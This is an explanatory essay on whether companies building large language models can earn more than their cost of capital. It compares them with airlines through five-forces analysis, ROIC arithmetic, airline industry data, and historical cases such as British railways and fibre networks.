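# Can companies that build large language models earn a return on their capital? The comparison with airlines

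## What does it mean to earn a return on capital, and why are model companies compared with airlines?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write, answer questions and produce code. A handful of companies, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), train the most capable models, known as frontier models, and sell access to them. These models cost enormous sums to build, and investors disagree about whether that money will earn a return.

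Since 2024, some skeptics have compared model companies with airlines. Flying became an ordinary part of life, but airlines as a group still earned less than their cost of capital. These skeptics mostly accept that language models are useful and may change the economy, but they doubt that the companies building them will keep much of the benefit.

### What a model company sells

A model company trains its own models at or near the frontier and sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic do little else, while Google does it inside a much larger business. The company pays for training, the computation that produces a model, before the first sale, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people then use the model. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and its cost rises with use. Both need compute (chips, data centres and power), which OpenAI and Anthropic largely rent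 from the biggest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Model companies sell tokens, pieces of text roughly the size of a short word. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes three ways Anthropic charges. The API, which brings in the most revenue, lets a customer's own software send text to the model and get text back; customers pay per token and commit to no minimum. Large businesses can instead reserve capacity at a fixed rate. Individuals subscribe for $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. At OpenAI, by contrast, ChatGPT has long brought in more revenue than the API. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, a tool that writes software on a programmer's instructions, as the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth, partly because customers use more tokens per task as they give it longer jobs.

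Anthropic owes fixed payments for compute in future years, but its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed this out from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

### Profit, economic profit and the price of a share

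Invested capital is the money that shareholders and lenders have tied up in running a business. If a business has invested capital of 100 and makes an after-tax operating profit of 6 in a year, its return on invested capital, or ROIC, is 6%.

Whether 6% is any good depends on the cost of capital: the yearly return that investors could expect elsewhere at the same risk, averaged over shareholders and lenders. (Analysts weight the average by how much each group put in, hence the abbreviation WACC, for weighted average cost of capital.) If lenders supplied a quarter of the money at 5% after tax, and shareholders supplied the rest and could get 9% elsewhere, the average is 8%. The business has to make 8 a year just to leave its investors as well off as they would have been somewhere else. Economic profit is the gap between the two rates, multiplied by the capital:

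(6% − 8%) × 100 = −2

So the business reports a profit of 6 but makes an economic loss of 2. Damodaran writes in *Measuring Excess Returns* that making money is easier than creating value.

The loss also shows up in the value of the business. Mauboussin and Callahan's *ROIC and the Investment Process* gives the break-even case, in which $100 that earns $7 a year forever is worth exactly $100 if the cost of capital is 7%. By the same arithmetic, $100 that earns $6 a year is worth only $75 if the cost of capital is 8%, so investors lose $25. If the business grows by raising another $100 on the same terms, they lose another $25. Growth therefore adds to the loss as long as the return stays below the cost of capital.

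The capital in this calculation is book value, roughly what the company has put into its operations, not what the stock market would pay for them. Damodaran (2007), in *ROC, ROIC and ROE*, uses Google's figures from that year to explain why. Dividing operating income of $3 billion by a market value of about $150 billion gives a return of only 2%, but most of that market value reflected investors' hopes for future growth. Dividing by the book value of $15 billion gives 20%, a much fairer measure of the return on investments Google had already made.

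ROIC can be misleading for model companies in particular, because accountants record a factory as an asset but usually record research, including model training, as an expense of the year. Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) point out in *Market-Expected Return on Investment* that the same reported loss can therefore come from heavy investment in something good or from running costs that exceed sales. When they counted $34 billion of Microsoft's 2020 operating expenses as investment, and deducted $27 billion for the declining value of earlier investments, after-tax operating profit rose from $48 billion to $55 billion with no change in cash.

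Renting also affects ROIC. In *Measuring the performance and value creation of capital-light businesses*, Goedhart and Gupta compare a company that owns its plant with one that has no plant of its own. The owner earns 7.3 after tax and the other 3.6, but the company without plant has so little capital that its ROIC is more than five times higher. After a 7.5% charge for capital, their economic profits are almost equal, at 3.175 and 3.225. A model company that rents its data centres could likewise have a very high ROIC, or a meaningless one, which is a reason to look at economic profit as well.

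Much of the disagreement over AI profits comes from people using one word for different measures. Suppose the same invented business has revenue of 50 a year, spends 20 on serving customers and 22.5 on research and overheads, and pays 20% tax on the remaining 7.5.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Revenue less the direct cost of serving customers, over revenue: 30 / 50 | 60% |
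| Operating margin | Revenue less all running costs, over revenue: 7.5 / 50 | 15% |
| ROIC | After-tax operating profit over invested capital: 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Economic profit | 6 less a capital charge of 8 | −2 |
| Return to someone who buys the whole business for 75 | Yearly cash over the price paid: 6 / 75 | 8% |

A writer could quote any row of this table in good faith. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) gave Anthropic's gross margin as −94% in 2024 and about +40% in 2025, one line after citing the data firm PitchBook's view that the labs' margins were still negative. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic each report profitability with and without training costs.

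The shareholder's return differs most from the other returns because it depends on the price paid for the shares. Mauboussin and Callahan describe a company that invests $1,000 and earns $200 a year on it, with a cost of capital of 10%. The market values the company at $2,000, so the company earns 20% on its capital while someone who buys its shares at that price earns 10%. A shareholder can also earn more than the company does. Anyone who bought the invented business above for 50 would make 12% a year, even though the business never covers its cost of capital.

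Anthropic's stock market listing is an extreme case. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), the shares opened on 19 November 2026 at 34% above the offer price, although the company had reported a net loss of $104 billion in nine months. Most of that loss involved no spending. Mowshowitz traces about $80 billion of it to notes that the company had issued to investors and had to revalue as its shares became more valuable. Neither the rise in the share price nor the size of the loss measures the return on the capital Anthropic has invested.

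### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison with airlines uses a method that Michael Porter, a Harvard professor, first set out in 1979. Porter (2008), in *The Five Competitive Forces That Shape Strategy*, argues that the structure of an industry decides how profitable its companies are over the medium and long run. He describes that structure by five forces: the power of suppliers to raise their prices, the power of buyers to push prices down, rivalry among existing companies, the threat of new entrants, and the threat of substitutes that do the same job in another way. Where all five are strong, hardly any company does well. Porter's standard example is the airline industry, and his example of the opposite is soft drinks. Between 1992 and 2006, American soft drink companies averaged a return on invested capital (ROIC) of 37.6% and airlines 5.9%, against 14.9% for all industries.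 The bottlers, who do the physical work of the soft drink trade, averaged 11.7%. Porter measures profit before tax, so these figures are higher than ROIC by the usual definition.

In late 2024, the programmer Cal Paterson applied this method to language models in *Building LLMs is probably not going be a brilliant business* (Paterson, 2024). He contrasts airlines, which are hard to run and earn little, with Coca-Cola, which makes large profits selling flavoured water that other companies bottle for it. Coca-Cola's ingredients are cheap and widely available, trademarks stop competitors from using its name, and many customers refuse a Pepsi. Airlines have none of these advantages. Paterson goes through the forces for companies that build language models and finds them closer to airlines.

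| Force | Airlines, in Paterson's account | Model companies, in Paterson's account |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Two makers of aircraft, and an airline has to commit to one of them | Nvidia, whose chips train the models whichever cloud company rents them out |
| Buyers | Travellers switch for a small difference in price | Users move readily from ChatGPT to Claude, and businesses build software that lets them swap models |
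| Rivals | Many airlines fly the same routes | Many vendors compete on price, and Facebook's parent, Meta, gives its model away |
| New entrants | Banks lend against aircraft, and trained staff are available | Published papers explain most of the techniques, and even a weak model finds customers if it is cheap |
| Substitutes | Trains and video calls | Mixed: a person can write the text, at a higher price and perhaps with fewer mistakes |

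Paterson considers whether a model company might escape poor returns by designing its own chips, building a brand that customers will not leave, or spending so much on research that smaller rivals give up. He thought the $6.6 billion that OpenAI had just raised was too little for the research strategy, and doubted that a brand could keep customers loyal to a product that takes in text and returns text. He writes that the technology may still turn out very well, and that companies building products on somebody else's model may prosper; web browsers became extremely advanced software even though Netscape, an early browser company, failed.

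The other much-quoted source is *AI’s $600B Question* (2024), an essay by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn was answering people who likened spending on AI chips to building railways. He argued that whoever owns the track between San Francisco and Los Angeles has some power over the price, because there is room for only so many tracks, while the owner of computing sold by the hour has much less. Without a monopoly or an oligopoly (a market in the hands of a few sellers), he wrote, businesses with high fixed and low marginal costs "almost always see prices competed down to marginal cost", and he gave airlines as the example. He was writing about the owners of data centres full of AI chips, but later writers applied the comparison to the companies that make the models. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (2026) does so and adds that changing models is easier than changing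 airlines, because a programmer only has to edit two lines of code, while a traveller must at least rebook.

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit, such as one more passenger or one more million tokens. Suppose a flight costs 10,000 to operate plus 20 for each passenger. With all 100 seats filled, the airline needs a fare of 120 to break even. But half an hour before departure, selling an empty seat for 60 still adds 40, and the airline can't sell that seat after takeoff. If every airline on the route reasons this way and 60 becomes the normal fare, a full plane loses 6,000. Porter lists the conditions that make such price wars likely: near-identical products with low switching costs, high fixed and low marginal costs, capacity that can only be added in large amounts, and a product that perishes if unsold. For a model company, an idle hour on a chip is like an empty seat, because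 it can't be sold later.

Writers have continued to make the comparison. The investment firm Foundational, in *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?* (2025), added that model companies must keep buying new and better models as airlines must renew their fleets, but that airlines at least have hub airports to defend. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur studied six capital-intensive industries, including aviation, for lessons about AI. They expect the price of using a model to fall towards marginal cost, but they also expect the companies to escape this pressure by selling products and services that are harder to leave. Brinkman, in *Will AI Become an Airline?* (2026), asked whether AI companies would keep most of the value they create, as search engines do, or pass it to customers, as airlines do.

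Model companies have grown a great deal since Paterson wrote. Investors then valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and a few months earlier Cahn had put its revenue at $3.4 billion a year. By January 2026 its annualized revenue was $20 billion. Sacra's analyst profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Porter treats growth as weak evidence about returns either way. It softens rivalry, but it can also strengthen suppliers and attract entrants, and he names personal computers as a fast-growing business that was among the least profitable.

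### The argument in steps

Put together, the essays make one argument:

1. A model company must spend heavily on training before it sells anything, and must do so again for each new model, because rivals soon match the old one.
2. Serving one more request costs little by comparison, and nobody can store an unused chip-hour, so a company gains from any sale priced above marginal cost.
3. Customers find rival models nearly interchangeable and can switch at little cost.
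4. Several companies compete at the frontier, others sell cheaper models or give them away, and new ones can enter, so neither one company nor a small group controls the market.
5. Under these conditions competition drives the price of using a model down towards marginal cost, which leaves too little to repay the training.
6. Powerful suppliers of chips and computing take much of whatever margin remains.
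7. Model companies therefore earn less than their cost of capital, however much the technology is worth to the people who use it.

High fixed costs and low marginal costs do not push prices down by themselves, and some economists fear they could lead to monopoly instead. Training a frontier model is expensive and asking it a question is cheap, much as a railway is expensive to build and cheap to run, so the market might end up with a single seller that charges what it likes. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out this argument and disputes it. The same costs can lead to monopoly or to ruinous price competition, depending on how many companies stay at the frontier and how much customers care which one they use.

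## Why have airlines earned less than their cost of capital?

McKinsey's *Which aviation subsectors are flying high and which face turbulence* finds that airlines as a group have earned less than their cost of capital every year since at least 1996, when its data begin. How far this applies to model companies depends on the causes. Terrorist attacks and limits on foreign ownership mostly affect airlines, but many other businesses have high fixed costs and a product that loses its value if it isn't sold in time.

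### The record since 1996

Most of the figures come from McKinsey and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. *Value Chain Profitability* (Smyth and Pearce, 2006), written for IATA, reported that airlines earned about 6% a year on their capital in the good years from 1996 to 2000, against a cost of capital of about 7.5%. From 2001 to 2004 they earned about 2%. Over the whole period, they fell short of their cost of capital by an average of $11.7 billion a year.

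Airlines did better in the 2010s. They made an operating profit every year from 2010 to 2019, according to IATA's *Understanding the pandemic's impact on the aviation value chain*, but they still made an economic loss. From 2012 to 2019 their return on invested capital averaged 2.4 percentage points below the cost of capital, and Travelpress' *Imbalance In The Value Chain* puts the shortfall at $17.9 billion a year. In 2012 airlines took in about $228 per passenger, including cargo and extras, and kept $2.56 after interest and tax, according to IATA's *Profitability and the air transport value chain*.

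The pandemic pushed ROIC down to −19.3% in 2020, and it recovered to 6.9% in 2023 and 2024. Then the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 and jet fuel prices roughly doubled. IATA's forecasts fell accordingly:

| Date of IATA's forecast | Year | ROIC | Cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2026 | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| June 2026 | 2026 | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| December 2026 | 2027 | 3.3% | 8.9% |

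The June figures come from IATA's *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026), the earlier ones from the trade magazine Air Cargo Week, and the latest from IANS's *Airlines globally likely to earn just $2.7 per passenger in 2027* (2026). The December 2026 outlook also lowered the figure for 2026 to 4.0%.

IATA represents airlines and uses these numbers to ask governments for lower taxes, tighter control of airport charges and looser ownership rules. McKinsey, which does the calculations, is a member of IATA's Strategic Partnership Program. The cost of capital is also an estimate, and in a good year small changes to it can change whether airlines appear to beat it. McKinsey's *Between ROIC and a hard place* described 2015 as the first year in which airlines beat their cost of capital, while IATA's *Aviation Value Chain* later showed them just missing it. But a revision of that size wouldn't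 remove an average gap of 2.4 points, and Porter's separate figures for the United States also show airlines far below other industries.

### How a full plane can lose money

Suppose a flight costs $18,000 to operate, plus $15 for each passenger. With 150 passengers, the airline needs an average fare of $18,000 / 150 + $15 = $135 to break even. But once it has decided to fly, it does better to sell a seat for anything above $15 than to leave it empty.

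An airline seat is worthless once the plane has left. An airline alone on a route could profit by selling the last few seats cheaply to people who would otherwise stay at home, but this is much harder with a rival.

Suppose two airlines, A and B, each fly one 150-seat plane between the same two cities. Every day 150 people make the trip, whatever the fare, and they all buy the cheaper ticket. If both airlines charge $255, each carries 75 people and breaks even. If A then cuts its fare and B doesn't, A carries all 150 people and B carries none.

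| Move | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $255 | 0 | 0 |
| A cuts to $200 | +9,750 | −18,000 |
| B cuts to $150 | −18,000 | +2,250 |
| A cuts to $120 | −2,250 | −18,000 |
| B cuts to $90 | −18,000 | −6,750 |

When A cuts its fare to $120, it knows it will lose $2,250 even with every seat full, but it would lose $18,000 if it kept the fare at $200. B faces the same choice a day later. In this simple version, the cuts stop only at $15, where neither airline recovers any of its fixed cost. If both agreed to charge $135, each would carry 75 people and still lose $9,000, because the route has only enough passengers to fill one of the two planes.

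Actual fares don't fall that far, partly because airlines can cancel flights. Fuel is almost a third of their operating costs, so suppose cancelling a flight saves $6,000 of the $18,000. A full plane is then worth flying at any fare above $55. Between $55 and $135, the airline loses money by flying but would lose more by cancelling, and this can continue for as long as it's committed to paying for the aircraft and crew. Airlines also recover some of the fixed cost by selling flexible tickets and better seats to people who will pay more.

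Even so, airlines don't recover all of a cost increase. IATA compared yearly changes in cost and revenue per unit of capacity from 1991 to 2025, and found that revenue moved by about 90 cents for each dollar that costs moved. The shortfall matters because airline margins are thin. If an airline with revenue of 100 and costs of 98 faced a 10% rise in costs, its revenue would rise to 108.8 and its costs to 107.8, which would halve its profit.

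### The empty core

In the price war above, two airlines have already committed their planes. Some economists think that fares would be unstable even if each airline could decide every morning whether to fly.

One proposed explanation uses core theory, which the economist Lester Telser applied to industries with large fixed costs. The core of a market is the set of deals that no group of buyers and sellers could improve on by trading only among themselves. If every possible deal leaves some group with a reason to walk away, the core is empty and no set of prices will last. The transport economist Kenneth Button examined whether this explanation applies to airlines in *Does the theory of the ‘core’ explain why airlines fail to cover their long-run costs of capital?* (2003).

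For example, suppose 200 people now want to travel on the same planes, each would pay up to $200, and an airline spends the $18,000 only if it flies.

1. Suppose that one plane flies. It leaves 50 people behind, who would rather pay more than stay at home, so they bid the fare up to $200.
2. At $200 the airline makes $9,750. The other airline has an idle plane and earns nothing, so it offers the same 150 people seats at $190, which would earn it $8,250.
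3. The two undercut each other until the fare reaches $135, where a full plane only breaks even. But there are still 50 people without seats who would pay more than $135, and the fare starts to rise again.

Flying both planes doesn't help. With 100 passengers each, both airlines need a fare of $195, and either could fill its 50 empty seats by cutting its fare to $190, which would leave the other with 50 passengers and a heavy loss.

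With 300 travellers the problem goes away, because both planes fill and nobody can do better by leaving. So the core is empty in this example because capacity comes in whole planeloads that don't match the number of passengers. Some who accept the theory conclude that price agreements and monopolies, which usually harm customers, might make an industry like this work better.

The writer David Oks still uses this argument to explain why airlines are always in financial trouble, according to View from the Wing's *Why Airlines Keep Going Bankrupt Even When Flights Are Packed*. I think it explains unstable fares better than it explains low returns. In the example, no airline knowingly flies a full plane for less than $135, because it can always choose not to fly. To explain decades of returns below the cost of capital, we also need a reason why airlines keep flying when they don't recover their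 costs.

### Entry, exit, buyers, wages and shocks

Airlines can easily enter a route because their main asset, the plane, can be moved. According to View from the Wing, if one airline finds a profitable route, another can send a plane there, and only a few congested airports offer any protection from new competitors.

Airlines leave the industry much more slowly than they enter it. Under American bankruptcy law, an airline can keep flying while it renegotiates its debts, and it may come back with lower costs than rivals that paid their debts in full. If it closes, other airlines can buy or lease its aircraft. Governments also support struggling airlines. The United States gave its airlines $5 billion in direct aid in 2001, though US Airways and United still filed for bankruptcy the following year. Many countries limit foreign ownership, so a strong airline often can't take over a weak one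 abroad. McKinsey's *Can the global airline industry continue its climb?* adds that states own some of the large airlines that persistently miss their cost of capital, and may value them for other reasons.

Passengers shop on price. When McKinsey asked them what makes them loyal to an airline, 48% named competitive prices, 36% comfort and 34% punctuality. Demand for flights stayed strong while fares rose after the pandemic, as Owens Thomsen notes in *2027 Outlook*, but people can be willing to pay more to fly without being willing to pay more for one airline than another. Competition has passed a lot of the benefit to passengers. After inflation, IATA's average return fare was 29% lower in 2025 than in 2016.

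Staff also capture much of the value in air travel, as do fuel suppliers, according to *Airline profitability* by the aviation research firm CAPA. Many airline workers belong to unions, and a strike is especially costly to an airline because it can't store its product. The average cost of an airline employee rose from about $64,000 in 2022 to $79,000 in 2025, according to IATA, although some of that was ordinary inflation.

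High fixed costs make every shock worse. The flight with 150 passengers paying $135 each just breaks even. If 15 of them stay at home, the airline loses $2,025 in fares and saves only $225, so a 10% fall in passengers produces a loss of $1,800. In 2020, global passenger traffic fell by 66%. Expensive fuel is a less reliable explanation for poor returns. McKinsey points out that fuel was fairly expensive in both 2023 and 2024, yet returns were comparatively good.

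### What Borenstein tested

Airlines often blame taxes and fuel for their losses. In *Why Can't US Airlines Make Money?* (2011), Severin Borenstein, an economist at Berkeley, examined these explanations along with weak demand and competition from low-cost airlines. He checked them against the record of American airlines since 1978, when Congress ended federal control of domestic fares and routes. These airlines lost $59 billion between 1979 and 2009, in 2009 dollars, according to *The Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines* (2011), an NBER summary of his work. This figure is an accounting loss, before any charge for the cost of capital.

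He found two major drivers. One was the fall in demand after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left demand still much weaker in 2009 than in 2000. The other was the gap in costs between the older airlines and the low-cost carriers, which persisted while the gap in their fares shrank.

Suppose an older airline's average cost is $135 per passenger and a newcomer's is $100. If the newcomer charges $100 and passengers will pay $35 extra for the older airline's network and service, both can survive. If passengers will pay only $10 extra, the older airline loses $25 on each of them until it cuts its costs.

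Borenstein did not find taxes or fuel to be major drivers of the losses, which matters because IATA has long asked for lower taxes. Most of the losses came in a single decade with an exceptional shock, which is some evidence against the view that airline economics made them inevitable. But the earlier years were also poor. Dempsey (2008), in the *Houston Law Review*, calculated that American airlines made a net profit of only $800 million on more than $400 billion of revenue in the first decade after deregulation, then lost $14 billion in the next five years. The longer version of Borenstein's paper, *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines*, is subtitled "A Preliminary Exploration" and covers only the United States up to 2009.

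### Who in aviation earns its cost of capital

Airlines buy from a long chain of other businesses, and some of these do much better. The table shows each sector's economic profit.

| Sector | Yearly average, 1996–2004 (Smyth and Pearce) | 2022 (IATA) | 2024 (McKinsey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | −$11.7 billion | −$45.6 billion | Loss |
| Airports | −$1.1 billion | Loss | About −$4 billion |
| Aircraft and engine makers | Profit | −$1.7 billion | Loss |
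| Aircraft leasing companies | Profit | Loss | Profit |
| Freight forwarders | Profit | About +$7 billion | Profit |
| Reservation systems | Profit | −$0.5 billion | Profit |

Freight forwarders arrange shipments and buy space on other companies' planes, so they need little capital. Reservation systems connect airlines with travel agents. According to Travelpress, every aviation sector except airlines earned more than its cost of capital from 2012 to 2019.

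IATA blames much of airlines' low returns on the power of suppliers. Only two companies make large long-haul aircraft, and most cities have one main airport. The evidence for this is good in some parts of the supply chain. *The commercial aerospace profit problem*, by the consultancy AlixPartners, estimates that engine makers and leasing companies took almost 90% of the $33 billion profit pool in commercial aerospace in 2024, because they controlled the supply of capacity during a shortage. But having few competitors didn't protect the aircraft makers, which had production problems. McKinsey lists aircraft and engine makers, as a group, among the three sectors with the largest economic losses that year.

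Supplier power also can't account for the whole shortfall. McKinsey calculates that aviation as a whole fell about $10 billion a year short of its cost of capital from 2012 to 2019. If airlines fell $17.9 billion short, the rest of the industry together earned about $8 billion more than its cost of capital. Even if airlines had captured all of that, they would still have fallen well short. In their earlier study, Smyth and Pearce estimated a smaller surplus for suppliers, $0.7 billion a year, but they left out the big oil companies because they couldn't separate jet fuel profits from the companies' other profits.

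### The airlines that do earn it

Some airlines regularly cover their cost of capital. Leaving out the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022, McKinsey found seven that did so every year from 2015 to 2024 and six more that missed only one year. McKinsey first reported that 41% of the airlines it tracks earned their cost of capital in 2024, and later revised this to 36%. Both figures are below the 46% of 2023 but above the range of about 15% to 25% that McKinsey's *Airlines' value on an upward trend* shows for 2000 to 2019.

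Much of the recent improvement came from a shortage of planes. Manufacturers delivered 24% fewer aircraft in 2023 than in 2018, and 30% fewer in 2024, while engine faults grounded many of those already in service. Airlines that wanted to add seats couldn't, so fares rose. This fits the pricing example. In 2023 and 2024, when few airlines could put another plane on a route, the gap between ROIC and the cost of capital was among the narrowest since 1996. The improvement may not last, because airlines have 18,100 aircraft on order, equal to almost 60% of the active fleet.

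Other airlines do well on routes where they're clearly the best choice. McKinsey found that, for one large airline, these markets were on average 24 times smaller than the ones where it faced the most competition. A hub helps an airline serve small markets because it can fill a plane to a small city with passengers arriving from many places.

Loyalty programmes give passengers a reason not to buy the cheapest ticket, and in the United States they also earn airlines a lot of money through credit cards. Shops there pay card fees of about 1.7%, compared with a cap of around 0.3% in most of Europe, which leaves more money for rewards. Baggage fees, seat selection and other extras grew from about 5% of airline revenue in 2010 to about 15% in 2024, and they usually have higher margins than tickets.

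Mergers also helped the large American airlines. Between 2008 and 2014 the Department of Justice allowed a series of mergers that reduced the number of large carriers from eight to four. IATA, which wants governments to allow more consolidation, reports that profits in the 2010s were highest in markets that were more open to it. Critics worry that the mergers raised fares. *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that competition on individual routes increased and fares kept falling. If that's right, the gains probably came more from larger networks and lower costs than from weaker competition.

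The benefits have gone mainly to the big network airlines. They now sell basic tickets that compete with the low-cost carriers, and they earn more from premium seats and loyalty cards. Rising wages have also narrowed the low-cost carriers' advantage. In McKinsey's early figures for 2024, a decade after the last of those mergers, North American airlines as a group still made a small economic loss.

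## Have other industries changed the world and paid their investors badly?

Like airlines, British railways in the 1840s and American fibre-optic networks around 2000 proved enormously useful but lost their shareholders a great deal of money. Cloud computing, contract chip making and patented medicines also need huge spending before the first sale, yet they have paid their investors very well. To judge the prospects of model companies, we need to know what separated the two groups.

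### How much of an invention's value the inventor keeps

A useful invention attracts imitators, and their competition lowers the price until customers get most of the benefit. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) gives the example of an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold. Other people soon learn how to do it too, and gold loses most of its value.

In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much inventors keep of the gains from their inventions. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving, or cut its price and pass the saving on to customers. Nordhaus used productivity, price and profit data for American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, rather than following individual inventions, to estimate how much of the savings became extra profit and how long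 that profit lasted.

Nordhaus found that companies at first kept about 7% of the value of their inventions as extra profit, and judged that this profit then shrank by about a fifth every year. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to the world, forever. The inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. At a discount rate of, say, 9%, the inventor's profits are worth $24 today and the whole invention is worth $1,111, so the inventor keeps 2.2%, which matches Nordhaus's estimate for the whole period. Harford gives the figure as 3.7%, which still leaves everyone else with 26 times as much as the innovators.

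Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate is an average over everything from new drugs to better warehouses, so it is a poor guide to any one company's share. It also relies on productivity statistics, which measure new kinds of product badly. More importantly, a small share of a large value can still be a good return. A company that spends $1 billion on an invention worth $100 billion, and keeps 2.2% of that value, gets back $2.2 billion. Nordhaus also counted only profits above the normal return on capital. His estimate shows that a technology can be worth far more to the world than to its owners, but it doesn't show that the owners earn less than their cost of capital. To find out whether they do, we have to look at particular industries.

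### British railways

Between 1844 and 1847, Parliament approved about 9,400 miles of new railway in a country that had about 2,000. Almost all the money came from private individuals, who put £44 million, or 7.3% of British GDP, into railways in 1847. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) calculated that investors were implicitly expecting railway revenue to grow from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

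Odlyzko traces the losses to several errors that compounded. Construction cost about 50% more than promoters had projected, revenue came in 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. Here is what that does to a typical mile of new line, using the £20,000 cost and £2,000 revenue that promoters promised on average:

| For each mile | Promised | With Odlyzko's errors |
|---|---|---|
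| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,300 |
| Yearly running costs | £800 | £650 |
| Yearly profit | £1,200 | £650 |
| Return on cost | 6% | 2.2% |

Investors could get about 3% from government bonds at the time, and thought 5% normal for shares.

An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, issued at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. Bondholders and owners of preference shares, who had first claim on the profits, almost always did well. So did the owners of small lines that larger companies had bought at high prices.

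The main cause of the railways' poor returns was overbuilding. Even honest, profitable railways lost money on new branches and expensive acquisitions. Companies kept building after the share price fell because a line had to be finished to earn even a little. Many people blamed fraud, and George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. But Odlyzko (2012) argues in *The Railway Mania* that the false accounts only hid the poor returns for a while.

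By 1905 British and Irish railways were taking in £109 million a year, far more than the £60 million that had been hoped for, but the demand came half a century late.

Most of the benefit of British railways went to passengers and businesses that shipped goods. Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009), in *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, studied 15 large companies. Their return on capital fell from about 5.6% in the early 1870s to about 4.5% in the early 1900s, against a cost of capital of about 5.75%. The paper also estimates the return to society, which is the railways' profits plus the value of cheaper and faster travel, divided by the money spent on building. It was 23% in 1870 and 35% in 1912.

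From 1870 to 1897 ordinary railway shares returned 6.7% a year after inflation, although the companies earned less than their cost of capital for most of that time. One reason is that buyers became willing to pay more for the same dividend. The average dividend yield fell from 3.7% in 1877 to 2.8% in 1897, so the price of each £1 of yearly dividend rose from about £27 to £36. After 1897 buyers paid less for the same dividend, and shareholders earned little or nothing until the First World War.

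### Fibre networks around 2000

During the internet boom, American telecom companies spent around $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks, and European phone companies spent a similar sum on 3G mobile licences. Odlyzko thinks the fibre investors made an even more obvious mistake than the railway investors, because simple arithmetic would have shown that demand couldn't fill the networks.

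Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow to almost 2,000 times its original size at the first rate and eight times at the second.

Once a trench is dug, laying more strands of fibre in it costs little extra, so several companies laid far more than they needed along the same routes. Engineers were also learning to send more data down each strand. Carrying more data over an empty network costs almost nothing, so the companies competed on price until prices collapsed, which ruined the networks' first owners. Global Crossing, which investors had valued at over $40 billion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and two Asian companies then agreed to buy a controlling stake for $250 million.

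Phone companies did badly on 3G licences because they bid too much for them at auction. Overbuilding was not the cause, since governments sold a fixed number of licences.

### Cars, aircraft and Buffett's lesson

In 1999, near the top of that boom, the investor Warren Buffett warned in talks to business leaders and friends that transforming the world doesn't make an industry a good investment. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999) summarizes these talks. Buffett had found at least 2,000 makes of car in American history, but by the 1990s only three American car companies were left, and they hadn't done especially well for investors. About 300 companies had made aircraft between 1919 and 1939, and only a handful survived. US airlines had made a combined profit of zero from the beginning of aviation to 1992. He concluded that investors should care less about how much an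 industry will change society than about whether a particular company has a lasting advantage over its competitors.

The car industry is a weaker example than its many failures suggest, because counting failures doesn't measure returns. Investors received about $250,000 for each $100 they had put into Ford in 1903 when Henry Ford bought them out in 1919. Someone who put $100 into each of 2,000 car makers and lost everything on all but Ford would still have come out ahead. General Motors also made large profits for decades before it went bankrupt in 2009. Most car makers did badly, mainly because so many of them competed for the same buyers, but a few early investors became very rich.

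Buffett's 2007 letter to the shareholders of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, sorts businesses by how much capital they need to grow. See's, a chocolate maker that Berkshire owned, earned $82 million before tax on $40 million of capital. Airlines were at the other extreme: they grow fast, need large amounts of capital to do it, and earn little on that capital. Value Research's *Buffett's Commandments* reprints this passage, in which Buffett admits that he too had once bought airline shares for Berkshire. He bought airline shares again in 2016, after the big American airline mergers, and sold them all in 2020.

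Buffett ranked FlightSafety, which trains pilots, between See's and the airlines. It needs a lot of capital, with 273 flight simulators that can cost more than $12 million each. After Berkshire bought it in 1996, FlightSafety added $509 million to its fixed assets and $159 million to its yearly operating earnings, a return of about 31% before tax. Buffett compared choosing a cheaper trainer to choosing the lowest bidder for surgery. Airlines also buy expensive machines, but their passengers choose by price.

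### Capital-heavy businesses that paid

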